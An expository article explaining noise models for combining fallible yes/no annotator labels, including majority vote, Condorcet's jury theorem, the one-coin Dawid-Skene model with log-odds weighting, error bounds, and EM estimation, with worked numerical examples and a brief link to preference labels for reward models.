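# Noise models for aggregating yes/no labels from non-expert annotators

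## Inferring a true answer from fallible yes/no votes

Label aggregation is the statistical problem of inferring the correct answer to a question from several people's answers, some of which are wrong. In the simplest case, the question is a yes/no one, such as whether a photograph shows a duck or whether one sentence follows from another. People disagree, and there is no recorded correct answer to check them against. A noise model is a set of assumptions, written as probabilities, about how their mistakes arise. A researcher can use it to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct.

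The Marquis de Condorcet studied this problem in 1785 for juries, and epidemiologists have used noise models since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from fallible diagnoses. Most recent work concerns data for machine learning, where the people answering (called workers, raters, labelers or annotators) are usually paid strangers with no special training.

Researchers became interested in non-expert annotators because they were cheap. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) put five language tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and bought 21,690 labels for $25.82. They collected ten labels for every item and compared them with existing expert labels. One task was textual entailment, in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump", but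 not from a report that a government plans to raise oil prices. The majority vote of ten non-experts matched the expert answer on 89.7 percent of pairs, while experts agreed with one another on 91 to 96 percent. In another task, rating the emotions in news headlines, the average of four non-experts was about as good as one expert. When annotators chose the sense of the word "president", their majority vote differed from the answer key on only one example, where they voted nine to one for a different answer and the key turned out to be wrong.

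Some annotators were very accurate, others were careless, and a few answered almost at random, so Snow and colleagues also tried giving some people's votes more weight than others'.

Companies that train AI systems now collect the same kind of data about what their systems write. An annotator may judge whether an output is correct, whether it is harmful, or which of two outputs is better. The last judgement, called a preference label, is also binary, and developers use it to train a reward model, which scores new outputs. A single annotator often supplies more than one kind of label. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes a dataset in which annotators choose between two responses and also mark, yes or no, whether each response leaks sensitive information or omits something the task needs.

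### The table of labels

The raw material is a table with one row per item and one column per annotator. An invented fragment looks like this:

| Item | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | – | yes | no | – | ? |
| 2 | – | no | – | no | yes | ? |
| 3 | no | – | yes | – | – | ? |
| 4 | – | yes | – | – | – | ? |

Let zᵢ be the true answer to item i, and let yᵢⱼ be the label that annotator j gave it. Each is either yes or no. The researcher wants to infer the true answers from the labels.

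Most cells are empty, because paying everyone to label everything would cost too much. *SQUARE* (Sheshadri and Lease, 2013), a benchmark of public crowd datasets, lists the size of each table. The entailment data has 800 sentence pairs, 164 annotators and 8,000 labels, so about 6 percent of the cells are filled. In a set of judgements about whether web pages are relevant to a search, the figure is below 1 percent. In a small set of bird photographs, by contrast, 39 annotators each labelled all 108 images. Gaps can leave an item with only a couple of labels, like items 3 and 4 above. They can also leave two annotators with few or no items in common, which makes the annotators hard to compare.

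The last column is also empty, because a project that could afford an expert answer for every item would not need non-expert annotators. A project can still mix in some gold questions, which are items whose answers it already knows.

Inferring a true answer from votes assumes that one exists. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, warn that an objective true answer does not always exist, and they name medical diagnosis, sentiment and artistic judgement as areas of doubt. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, develops this concern for feedback on AI outputs. When annotators judge whether a statement is true, their labels are evidence about a fact, and counting votes can bring a developer closer to it. When they judge whether an output offends the community's standards, the share who answer yes may itself be the fact of interest,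 and reducing it to a single yes discards information. A developer who asks only which output annotators prefer may not be seeking evidence about anything.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) places label aggregation close to epistemic voting, a concept from social choice theory (the study of voting rules) in which an election is a way to find a truth that exists before anyone votes. Every noise model assumes that such a truth exists. The assumption is fairly safe when annotators judge whether something is a duck, but less so when they judge whether it is harmful.

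### Majority vote and the jury theorem

The obvious way to fill in the column is majority vote, which takes whichever label more annotators gave. Item 1 becomes yes and item 2 becomes no. Item 3 is a tie, which researchers usually break at random, and item 4 has only Ben's label, so it takes that one. Majority vote requires no estimates, and *Perspectives in Play* (2025) still describes it as the most common way to aggregate labels in machine learning.

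Condorcet's jury theorem is the mathematical case for majority voting. As formulated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability of a correct majority then rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

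Suppose 11 annotators are each right 75 percent of the time. The majority is wrong when five or fewer of them are right, and the chance of that is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.75ᵏ × 0.25¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 5, ≈ 0.034,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k annotators are right. So a crowd whose members each get one item in four wrong gets about one item in 29 wrong. With three such annotators the majority errs on 15.6 percent of items, and with 21 on about 0.6 percent.

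The easiest way to see why larger groups do better is to add two annotators at a time. The new annotators can change the result only if the existing group was split by a single vote, in which case the existing majority is right with probability p. Given such a split, the probability that the majority is wrong and both new annotators are right, which corrects the result, is (1 − p)p². The probability that the majority is right and both new annotators are wrong, which makes the result wrong, is p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger exactly when p is above one half, and at p = 0.75 it is three times as large.

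By the same argument, majority voting lowers accuracy when annotators are more often wrong than right. If eleven annotators are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority is correct on only about 25 percent of items, so a project would do better to ask just one of them.

Majority vote counts everyone equally, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, so it is the natural rule only when annotators are equally reliable and err independently. Real crowds don't fully meet either condition. Snow and colleagues, for example, found that their workers varied in reliability.

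### From labels to probabilities

A noise model accounts for annotators' errors explicitly instead of just counting votes. For each annotator, it specifies the probability of a yes label when the true answer is yes and when it is no. The simplest version, the one-coin model, derives both probabilities from a single accuracy per annotator.

Those probabilities describe how likely each label is given the true answer. The researcher needs the posterior, which is the probability that the true answer is yes given the labels. Bayes' rule calculates it by combining the labels with a prior, the probability that the answer is yes before anyone has looked at the labels. A natural choice for the prior is the prevalence, written π, which is the share of all items whose true answer is yes.

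The arithmetic is simplest in odds. Suppose 20 percent of items are true yeses, so the prior odds of yes are 1 to 4, and an annotator who is right 75 percent of the time on every item says yes. She would say yes with probability 0.75 if the truth were yes and 0.25 if it were no, a ratio of 3, so the odds become 3 to 4. The posterior probability of yes is 3/7, or about 43 percent. The answer is still probably no because true yeses are rare. A second independent yes from someone equally accurate raises the odds to 9 to 4, or about 69 percent.

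In general each label multiplies the odds by its own ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and for one item the rule reads

log [P(z = yes | labels) / P(z = no | labels)] = log [π / (1 − π)] + Σⱼ log [P(yⱼ | z = yes) / P(yⱼ | z = no)],

with the sum running over the annotators who labelled the item. An empty cell adds nothing. Nor does a label from someone who clicks yes on 90 percent of items whatever they show, since 0.9 divided by 0.9 is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The result is still a vote, but one in which the size of each vote depends on who cast it and which way.

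Adding up the terms like this is valid only under conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one annotator's error carries no information about another's. Good annotators' labels will still often agree, because they are responding to the same truth, but the assumption is that the labels are related only through that truth.

A weighted vote can overturn a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, 20 percent of items are true yeses and three annotators answer yes, yes and no. (The original has numbered categories in place of yes and no.)

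| Annotator | Label given | Probability of that label if the truth is yes | Probability if the truth is no | Effect on the odds of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | 0.75 | 0.40 | × 1.9 |
| Second | yes | 0.65 | 0.30 | × 2.2 |
| Third | no | 0.10 | 0.80 | ÷ 8 |

The two yeses together multiply the odds of yes by about 4, and the single no divides them by 8. The no outweighs the two yeses combined because the third annotator hardly ever says no when the true answer is yes. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, the posterior probability of yes is 0.11. With a prior of one half it would still be only 0.34, so the inferred answer does not depend on the low prevalence.

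All this assumes that the annotators' error rates are known. Snow and colleagues estimated these rates for their workers by checking each worker's answers against a sample of expert answers. The resulting weighted vote beat plain majority vote on the entailment task by an average of 4 percentage points.

A researcher can also use the posterior to judge how far to trust the answer, provided that it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. The vote share is a poor substitute, because if 11 independent annotators are each right 75 percent of the time, the correct answer gets about three quarters of the votes on average, yet the majority is right on more than 96 percent of items. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) tested 39 datasets labelled by people and found that vote shares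 were underconfident on average, as this example suggests, while the methods built on noise models were overconfident. They also proved that the posterior from Bayes' rule is perfectly calibrated when the labels arise the way the model assumes, so the overconfidence must come from badly estimated error rates or a model that does not match how people err.

### Random and systematic error

A model can go wrong by treating a systematic error as a random one. The distinction comes from the science of measurement. The JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the field's international vocabulary, defines systematic error as the part of the error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" across repeated measurements, and random error as the part that varies unpredictably.

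An annotator who knows what a duck looks like but hits the wrong key makes a random error. The next annotator will probably not make the same mistake on that photograph, so a few more labels will outvote it. An annotator who believes that grebes are ducks makes a systematic error, and will make it again on every grebe. Collecting repeat labels does not correct this kind of error. The Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program's *Types of Measurement Error*, a US government guide to dietary surveys, states that repeat measures cannot reduce or eliminate systematic error.

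When several people label the same item, one annotator's tendency to say yes too readily can offset another's reluctance. Biases that many annotators share do not cancel, and they also do more harm than random mistakes when the labels are used to train a model. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trained neural networks on simulated labels and found that the networks could disregard random mistakes even when annotators agreed poorly. When the simulated annotators overused one label, the networks learned to overuse it too. Their test scores could then be too high, because the test labels had the same bias.

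Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010), in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, showed Mechanical Turk workers 240 images: 50 photographs each of mallards, American black ducks, Canada geese and red-necked grebes, plus 40 with no bird or none clearly visible. For each image, forty workers said whether they could see a duck. Their labels suggested at least three groups of annotators. One group separated ducks from everything else, another counted grebes as ducks, and a third counted both grebes and geese as ducks.

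Majority vote among 40 annotators was right on 68.3 percent of the images. If the annotators had erred independently and each been right only 60 percent of the time, the majority would have been right on about 90 percent. The annotators worked separately, but they tended to make the same mistakes because they were looking at the same birds, including red-necked grebes, which look much like ducks.

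## Symmetric flip noise with one error rate per annotator

In the one-coin model, annotator j gives the true answer with probability pⱼ and the opposite answer with probability 1 − pⱼ, which is her flip rate. The name comes from picturing a biased coin toss that decides whether she reports the truth or its opposite. *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (Li, Yu and Zhou, 2013) calls it the symmetric Dawid-Skene model, because it is a special case of a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for combining the judgements of several doctors.

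Suppose for the moment that a researcher knows the true answers and the accuracies. The probability of the whole table of labels is then

P(labels | z, p) = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ pⱼ^[yᵢⱼ = zᵢ] × (1 − pⱼ)^[yᵢⱼ ≠ zᵢ],

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, and the product runs over the filled cells. Each correct label contributes a factor of pⱼ, and each wrong one a factor of 1 − pⱼ. Read as a function of the unknown true answers and accuracies, this expression is the likelihood.

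In the invented table of labels, Ben and Dev say no to item 2 and Eva says yes. If their accuracies are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, these three labels have probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224 when the true answer is no, and 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.036 when it is yes. The labels are about six times as likely when the true answer is no, so with an even prior the posterior probability of no is 86 percent.

### The best rule when accuracies are known

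A project usually has to estimate its annotators' accuracies, but the case where it knows them shows what the best possible rule looks like. Under the one-coin model, a yes from annotator j multiplies the odds of yes by pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ), and a no divides them by the same amount. In logarithms, each of her votes therefore has the same size,

wⱼ = log [pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)],

and the label only determines its sign. The researcher starts from log [π/(1 − π)], adds wⱼ for every yes, subtracts wⱼ for every no, and answers yes if the total is above zero. Manino, Tran-Thanh and Jennings (2019), in *Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification*, keep a running total of this kind for each item as labels arrive, so that they can send the next annotator to the item whose total is closest to zero.

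No rule makes fewer errors on average than the weighted vote. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short proof for an even prior. If the true answer is yes, and Ana is right while Ben and Chloe are wrong, the labels are the same as if the true answer were no, and Ana were wrong while the other two were right. Every pattern of right and wrong annotators has a mirror image like this. Any rule that uses only the labels must give the same answer in both cases, so it is right in one and wrong in the other. The weighted vote is right in the more probable case.

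Nitzan and Paroush derived these weights in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), while studying how people with a common goal, such as a firm's department heads, should combine their judgements. Shapley had proved the same result in 1979. Shapley and Grofman note in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984) that the mathematics was already known in pattern recognition and automata theory, and cite a 1961 thesis on making digital systems more reliable.

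| Accuracy | Weight of a vote |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

If all annotators have the same accuracy, above one half, their weights are equal and (with an even prior) the rule is majority vote. An annotator with accuracy 0.5 is guessing, so her vote has zero weight. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so a yes counts as evidence for no. An annotator who is right 10 percent of the time is as useful as one who is right 90 percent of the time, provided the researcher knows which of the two she is. The weights rise steeply as accuracy approaches 1. It takes six annotators with accuracy 0.6 to outvote one with accuracy 0.9, and twelve to outvote one with accuracy 0.99.

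Suppose that an annotator with accuracy 0.9 says yes, four annotators with accuracy 0.6 say no, and the prior is even. The yes vote adds 2.20 to the log-odds of yes, and the four no votes subtract 4 × 0.405 = 1.62. The total is 0.58 in favour of yes, which gives odds of about 1.78 to 1 and a posterior probability of 0.64, whereas majority vote would answer no.

With an even prior, the four weaker annotators in this group can't outvote the strong one, so the weighted vote always gives her answer. It is right on 90 percent of items, while majority vote is right on about 79 percent. The other four labels still affect how confident the researcher should be. The posterior probability of her answer is 0.64 if all four disagree with her and 0.98 if all four agree. Their labels can also change the answer when the prior is uneven. If only 20 percent of items are true yeses, the total starts at −1.39,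 as if someone with accuracy 0.8 had already voted no. The posterior probability of yes in the example then drops to 0.31, so the answer becomes no.

The weaker annotators' influence depends on who else is in the group. Shapley and Grofman consider five people with accuracies 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Following one of the two best members gives 90.0 percent accuracy, majority vote gives 87.7 percent, and the weighted vote gives 92.7 percent. The weighted vote follows the two best members when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when they don't. In a group of three with accuracies 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7, the best member outweighs the other two combined. If the weakest member's accuracy rises to 0.65, any two members outweigh the third, and majority vote becomes the best rule.

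The weights don't have to be exact. In the group of five, weights of 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 give the same answer as the log-odds weights for every possible set of votes, so a researcher could misjudge the accuracies somewhat without changing any answers.

### How fast the error falls

A short calculation bounds the error of the weighted vote when the accuracies are known. Any given set of labels could have arisen with a true yes or with a true no, and the rule errs when the less probable of the two is the case. The smaller of two positive numbers is never more than the square root of their product. Adding up these square roots over all possible sets of labels leaves one factor per annotator, and with an even prior the result is

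P(error) ≤ ½ × ∏ⱼ 2√(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)).

An annotator who guesses contributes a factor of 1, which leaves the bound unchanged. The factor is 0.98 for an accuracy of 0.6, 0.87 for 0.75 and 0.60 for 0.9. In *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error*, Kontorovich and Avital (2024) extended the bound to uneven priors by replacing the ½ with √(π(1 − π)), and proved a corresponding lower bound. For the earlier crowd of 11 annotators with accuracy 0.75, the exact error is 3.4 percent, and the lower and upper bounds are 1.7 and 10.3 percent.

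Because every new annotator multiplies the bound by a factor below 1, the error falls exponentially. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, proved that this exponential rate is exact for large crowds, so no cleverer rule can beat it. The number of annotators needed to bring the error down to ε is approximately

n ≈ log(1/ε) / I, where I is the average of −log [2√(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))].

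For an error of 1 percent, the formula gives 226 annotators with accuracy 0.6, 32 with accuracy 0.75, or 9 with accuracy 0.9. The exact numbers are about 130, 19 and 5. The formula overstates the number of annotators needed at modest targets like this one because it keeps only the exponential part of the error. Either way, a project needs roughly 25 times as many annotators at accuracy 0.6 as at 0.9.

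Real crowds are mixed, and Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, found that two summaries of a mixed crowd determine how fast its error falls. One is the average of (2pⱼ − 1)², written ν̄, which is 0 if everyone guesses and 1 if everyone is always right. The other is the average ability, μ̄, which is the average accuracy after replacing any pⱼ below one half with 1 − pⱼ (since a researcher could reverse those labels). Average ability enters the bound through the quantity

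D = (2μ̄ − 1) × log [μ̄ / (1 − μ̄)].

The error shrinks like exp(−c n max(ν̄, D)), where n is the number of annotators and c is a constant. Gao and Zhou proved that, for the hardest crowds, no method can improve on this except by changing c. Their result also covers the case where the annotators' accuracies are estimated from the labels, given enough items and some technical conditions.

When the accuracies are known, the part involving ν̄ follows from the product bound. The factor 2√(p(1 − p)) equals √(1 − (2p − 1)²), which is at most exp(−(2p − 1)²/2), so the product of n such factors is at most exp(−nν̄/2). But ν̄ cannot exceed 1, so it hardly distinguishes a very good crowd from a nearly perfect one. D has no upper limit, and it dominates when every annotator is highly accurate.

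| Crowd | Average ability μ̄ | ν̄ | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has accuracy 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| One in five is always right, the rest guess | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Everyone has accuracy 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 4.50 |
| Everyone has accuracy 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 6.89 |

The first two crowds have the same average accuracy but very different values of ν̄. Suppose 20 annotators, drawn at random from one of these crowds, label an item. Majority vote errs about 19 percent of the time in either crowd, because a randomly chosen annotator is right with probability 0.6. Weighting can't help in the uniform crowd. In the mixed crowd, a researcher who knows the accuracies has to guess only when none of the 20 is an expert. This happens 1.2 percent of the time, and half of the guesses are right, so the error rate is 0.6 percent.

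The error bounds differ in the same way. Li and colleagues proved that when everyone labels every item and the average accuracy p̄ is above one half, the error of majority vote is at most exp(−n(2p̄ − 1)²/2). The ν̄ bound has the same form but uses the average of (2pⱼ − 1)² instead of (2p̄ − 1)². That average exceeds (2p̄ − 1)² by the variance of 2pⱼ − 1, so weighting helps more when annotators' accuracies vary more.

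Gao and Zhou show that in a growing crowd of perfect experts and guessers, the accuracy of majority vote approaches that of a guess if the number of experts grows more slowly than the square root of the crowd size. With 10 experts among 10,000 annotators, for example, the guessers' yes and no votes typically differ by about 100, far more than the experts' 10 votes can offset, and the majority is wrong about 46 percent of the time.

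Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, use the average of (2p − 1)² to work out how many labels each item needs. They call annotators who are always right "hammers" and those who guess "spammers". In a crowd made up of these two types, the average is the share of hammers, q. The number of labels needed per item to reach a target error rate ε grows in proportion to (1/q) × log(1/ε). Halving the share of hammers therefore doubles the number of labels, as does cutting the target error rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent.

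### Five assumptions

The one-coin model, as researchers use it to infer answers from labels, makes five assumptions:

1. Errors are symmetric: an annotator is as accurate on true yeses as on true noes.
2. An annotator's accuracy is the same on every item.
3. Errors are conditionally independent.
4. Annotators are on average better than chance.
5. Every item has a true answer.

Assumption 1 rules out bias towards one answer, such as a habit of marking messages as harmful when in doubt. If 20 percent of items are true yeses, an annotator who clicks yes on everything has an accuracy of 0.2. Her labels carry no information, but that accuracy gives her a one-coin weight of −1.39, so the rule wrongly counts each of her yeses as evidence for no.

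Hard items violate assumption 2, as *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2015) points out. Items that almost anyone would mislabel violate it too. The assumption also excludes annotators who get tired, improve with practice, or know more about some items than others. Gao and Zhou describe a crowd in which half the annotators are right 80 percent of the time on a common type of item and guess on a rare type, while the other half do the reverse. The second group's accuracy over all items is barely above 50 percent, so the weighted vote gives almost no weight to the only annotators who understand the rare items.

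Suppose there are 11 annotators in each group and 1 percent of items are rare. The weighted vote is right on only half of the rare items, while majority vote is right on 93 percent of them. The weighted vote still makes fewer errors overall (1.7 percent against 6.7 percent) because it does better on the common items. As the crowd grows, majority vote keeps improving on both types of item, but the weighted vote hardly improves on rare items.

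Assumption 3 excludes annotators who copy one another and people who work alone but share a misconception, like those who took grebes for ducks. Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the only restrictive assumption in their analysis, since a researcher can easily estimate the prevalence. Shapley and Grofman describe an extreme case in which agreement is a bad sign. One of three people is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which, and the other two are each right, say, 80 percent of the time, independently of each other. If all three agree, they must all be wrong, yet a weighted vote that assumed independence would give their answer its highest confidence.

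Assumption 4 is unnecessary when the accuracies are known, because negative weights correct for people who are usually wrong, but it is essential when a researcher has only the labels. Reversing every true answer and replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p leaves the likelihood unchanged, so, as Karger and colleagues note, the researcher cannot tell from the labels alone which version is correct. When Li and colleagues simulated crowds whose average accuracy was below one half, the rule that used the true accuracies made almost no errors, while the one that used estimated accuracies got nearly every item wrong. Assumption 4 therefore rules out questions that most people misunderstand.

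Assumption 5 rules out questions of taste and questions too vague to have one correct answer. To handle such questions, Karger and colleagues, like Shapley and Grofman, suggest defining the true answer as whatever most of a very large crowd would say. Annotators are then better than chance on average by definition, so assumption 4 holds automatically. However, this definition also counts common mistakes as true, so if most people would call a grebe a duck, "duck" becomes the correct label.

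According to Manino and colleagues, theorists still use the model because it lets them study the basic properties of crowdsourcing without the complications of more realistic models, and because the results usually extend easily to questions with more than two possible answers. The model also needs little data. In the textual entailment dataset, the average annotator supplied 49 labels. Even with an answer key, an accuracy near 0.8 estimated from 49 labels would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Estimating separate accuracies for true yeses and true noes, with the labels split evenly between them, would raise the standard error of each to about 8 points.

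## Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A weighted vote requires each annotator's accuracy, which we can estimate without an answer key from how often the annotators agree with one another. Someone who guesses agrees with everybody about half the time, however accurate the others are. Two people who are usually right agree more often than that, because their labels both tend to match the true answer.

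To make this exact, code yes as +1 and no as −1, so that the product of two labels is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. Each label is then the true answer multiplied by +1 if the annotator is right and by −1 if she is wrong. Multiplying two annotators' labels on the same item cancels the true answer, because its square is 1, and leaves only their two right-or-wrong factors. Annotator j's factor averages pⱼ − (1 − pⱼ) = 2pⱼ − 1, which Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers*, call her skill. It is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for a guesser and −1 for someone who is always wrong. If the two annotators err independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

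E[y₁y₂] = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

A researcher can observe the left side, which is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The formula holds at any prevalence because the true answer cancels.

The rate at which two annotators agree is not enough to determine their accuracies. If Ana and Ben agree on 74 percent of items, the product of their skills is 0.48. Their accuracies could be 0.9 and 0.8, 1 and 0.74, or both about 0.85. A third annotator adds two equations but only one unknown.

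| Pair | Agreement rate | Product of skills |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Ana and Chloe | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Ben and Chloe | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two products that include Ana's skill and dividing by the third cancels Ben's and Chloe's skills and leaves the square of Ana's: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Her skill is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy 0.9. The same calculation gives Ben a skill of 0.6 and Chloe one of 0.4, so their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7.

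The derivation uses conditional independence to replace the average of a product with a product of averages. Annotators who make the same mistakes agree more often than independence implies, so the formula overstates their accuracy.

The method also needs more data than checking labels against an answer key. If the three annotators label the same 100 items, Ana's estimated accuracy has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 points with an answer key. Reaching 3 points without the key takes about seven times as many items.

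*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) uses a more general model in which annotators have separate error rates on true yeses and true noes. Three annotators are again enough to estimate these rates if none of them is guessing, but one or two generally are not. Two can be enough if the researcher can split the items into two groups with different prevalences, for example using a classifier's scores. Each group then has three observable rates (how often each annotator says yes, and how often both do), and these six rates determine the four error rates and the two prevalences.

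### The mirror image

The square roots could also all be negative. Skills of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 have the same pairwise products as 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so annotators with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree with one another exactly as often as Ana, Ben and Chloe do. This second solution reverses every inferred answer, and, as before, we cannot rule it out from the labels alone.

Agreement can still sort annotators into two groups, because two people with skills of the same sign agree more than half the time and two with opposite signs agree less than half the time. Only assumption 4, that annotators are on average better than chance, identifies the group that is usually right. Ma and colleagues apply it by requiring the skills to have a positive sum. Hanada and Futami instead suggest assuming that one chosen annotator says yes more often when the true answer is yes than when it is no.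 A project with a few gold questions can use them to choose between the two solutions instead of relying on an assumption, since the solutions give opposite answers to each one.

### Expectation-maximisation, step by step

Pairwise agreement is hard to use when pairs of annotators share few items, and in the textual entailment data the average pair shares fewer than three. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents an algorithm that uses all the labels at once. Dawid and Skene wanted to estimate errors in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. They described the algorithm as a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that make the observed data most probable.

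The difficulty is circular. With the true answers, a researcher could count each annotator's mistakes, and with the accuracies, she could infer the answers by Bayes' rule. Expectation-maximisation, or EM, starts with rough answers and alternates between the two calculations. For the one-coin model it works like this:

1. Give each item a provisional probability of yes, such as the share of its labels that are yes.
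2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy as the average provisional probability of the labels she gave. This is the maximisation step, or M-step.
3. Recalculate each item's probability of yes from those accuracies, using Bayes' rule. This is the expectation step, or E-step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that four annotators each label the same six items, and that the prior is even.

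| Item | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Share of yes labels | Probability of yes after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | no | no | no | no | 0 | 0.06 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | no | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Ana said yes to item 1, which has a provisional probability of 0.75, and no to item 2, where no has a probability of 1. Continuing down her column, her estimated accuracy is

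(0.75 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.50 + 0.75) / 6 = 0.75.

Ben and Chloe each have an estimated accuracy of 0.67, and Dev has 0.58. The odds that a label is correct are 3 for Ana, 2 for Ben and Chloe, and 1.4 for Dev. Majority vote ties on item 5, where Ana and Ben say yes and Chloe and Dev say no. The E-step computes the odds of yes as (3 × 2) / (2 × 1.4) = 2.14, a probability of 0.68. The estimate favors yes because Ana and Ben agree with the others more often on the remaining items.

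The second M-step raises Ana's estimated accuracy to 0.84 and Ben's to 0.74, leaves Chloe's almost unchanged at 0.68, and lowers Dev's to 0.51. Over the next three rounds Ana's estimate rises to 0.91, 0.95 and 0.96, and it eventually approaches 1. By then the inferred answers match Ana's labels. Six items are far too few to show that anyone is infallible. The estimate gets this high because the algorithm scores Ana against answers that depend more and more on Ana's own labels.

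If Ana's estimated accuracy reaches exactly 1, it can never change. Her label then decides the answer to every item, so the next M-step sets her accuracy to 1 again. An estimate of 0 gets stuck in the same way. Gao and Zhou point out this problem and avoid it by keeping every estimate between λ and 1 − λ for some small λ.

### Local optima and starting points

EM never lowers the likelihood, but the likelihood can have several peaks, and EM may stop at a poor one. If EM starts from the assumption that Dev is always right, it adopts Dev's six answers and never revises them. The observed labels are less than a quarter as probable under that solution as under the one that gives Ana a high accuracy. If everyone starts with an accuracy of one half, every item gets a probability of one half and stays there. Starting from the reversed vote shares leads to the mirror-image solution, in which every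 estimated answer is reversed.

Majority vote is the usual starting point, and *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) notes that it takes less computation than more elaborate methods. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) describes a faster variant of EM that also begins with a majority vote. It proves that the algorithm converges rapidly to a local maximum if it starts close enough to one, but doesn't guarantee that this is the global maximum.

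Gold questions can improve EM's initial estimates. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and images, used EM to combine yes/no judgements about whether a label applied to the audio or visual part of a sample. It kept the answers to the gold items fixed throughout and initially estimated each annotator's error rates from her record on those items. The in-house experts had no such record, so it gave each of them a prior equivalent to 50 observations in favour of being right.

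The message-passing algorithm of Karger and colleagues depends much less on its starting values. It links each annotator to each item she labelled, and each link carries two numbers, called messages. The message from an item to an annotator is the sum of the other annotators' labels on that item, weighted by their current reliability. The message from an annotator to an item measures how well her labels on her other items match the current answers. Leaving out the label on the link itself prevents an annotator's label from directly counting as evidence of her own reliability, as Ana's did in the EM example. After enough rounds, each item's answer is the sign of the reliability-weighted sum of its labels. The calculation approximates the leading singular vector of the label table, which is the single pattern of answers and reliabilities that best accounts for the table, so nearly any start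 with a positive average leads to the same result.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, keep EM but replace its starting point. They divide the annotators into three groups, average the labels within each group, and tabulate how these averages vary together across items. A spectral method, which uses the eigenvectors of these tables, recovers the groups' error rates, from which they derive each individual's. For the one-coin model they need only the three-annotator formula. They apply it to each annotator using the two others whose rate of agreement with each other is furthest from one half, to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. If the estimated accuracies average below one half, they subtract each from 1. Given enough annotators and items, a single round of EM from this start is close to the best any method could do. For the one-coin model, the number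 of items their proof requires grows as the inverse sixth power of the third-best annotator's distance from guessing, so if that distance is halved, the proof requires 64 times as many items.

Gao and colleagues explain that one round can be enough because, once the accuracy estimates are close to the truth, Bayes' rule already gives answers with the best possible exponential error rate.

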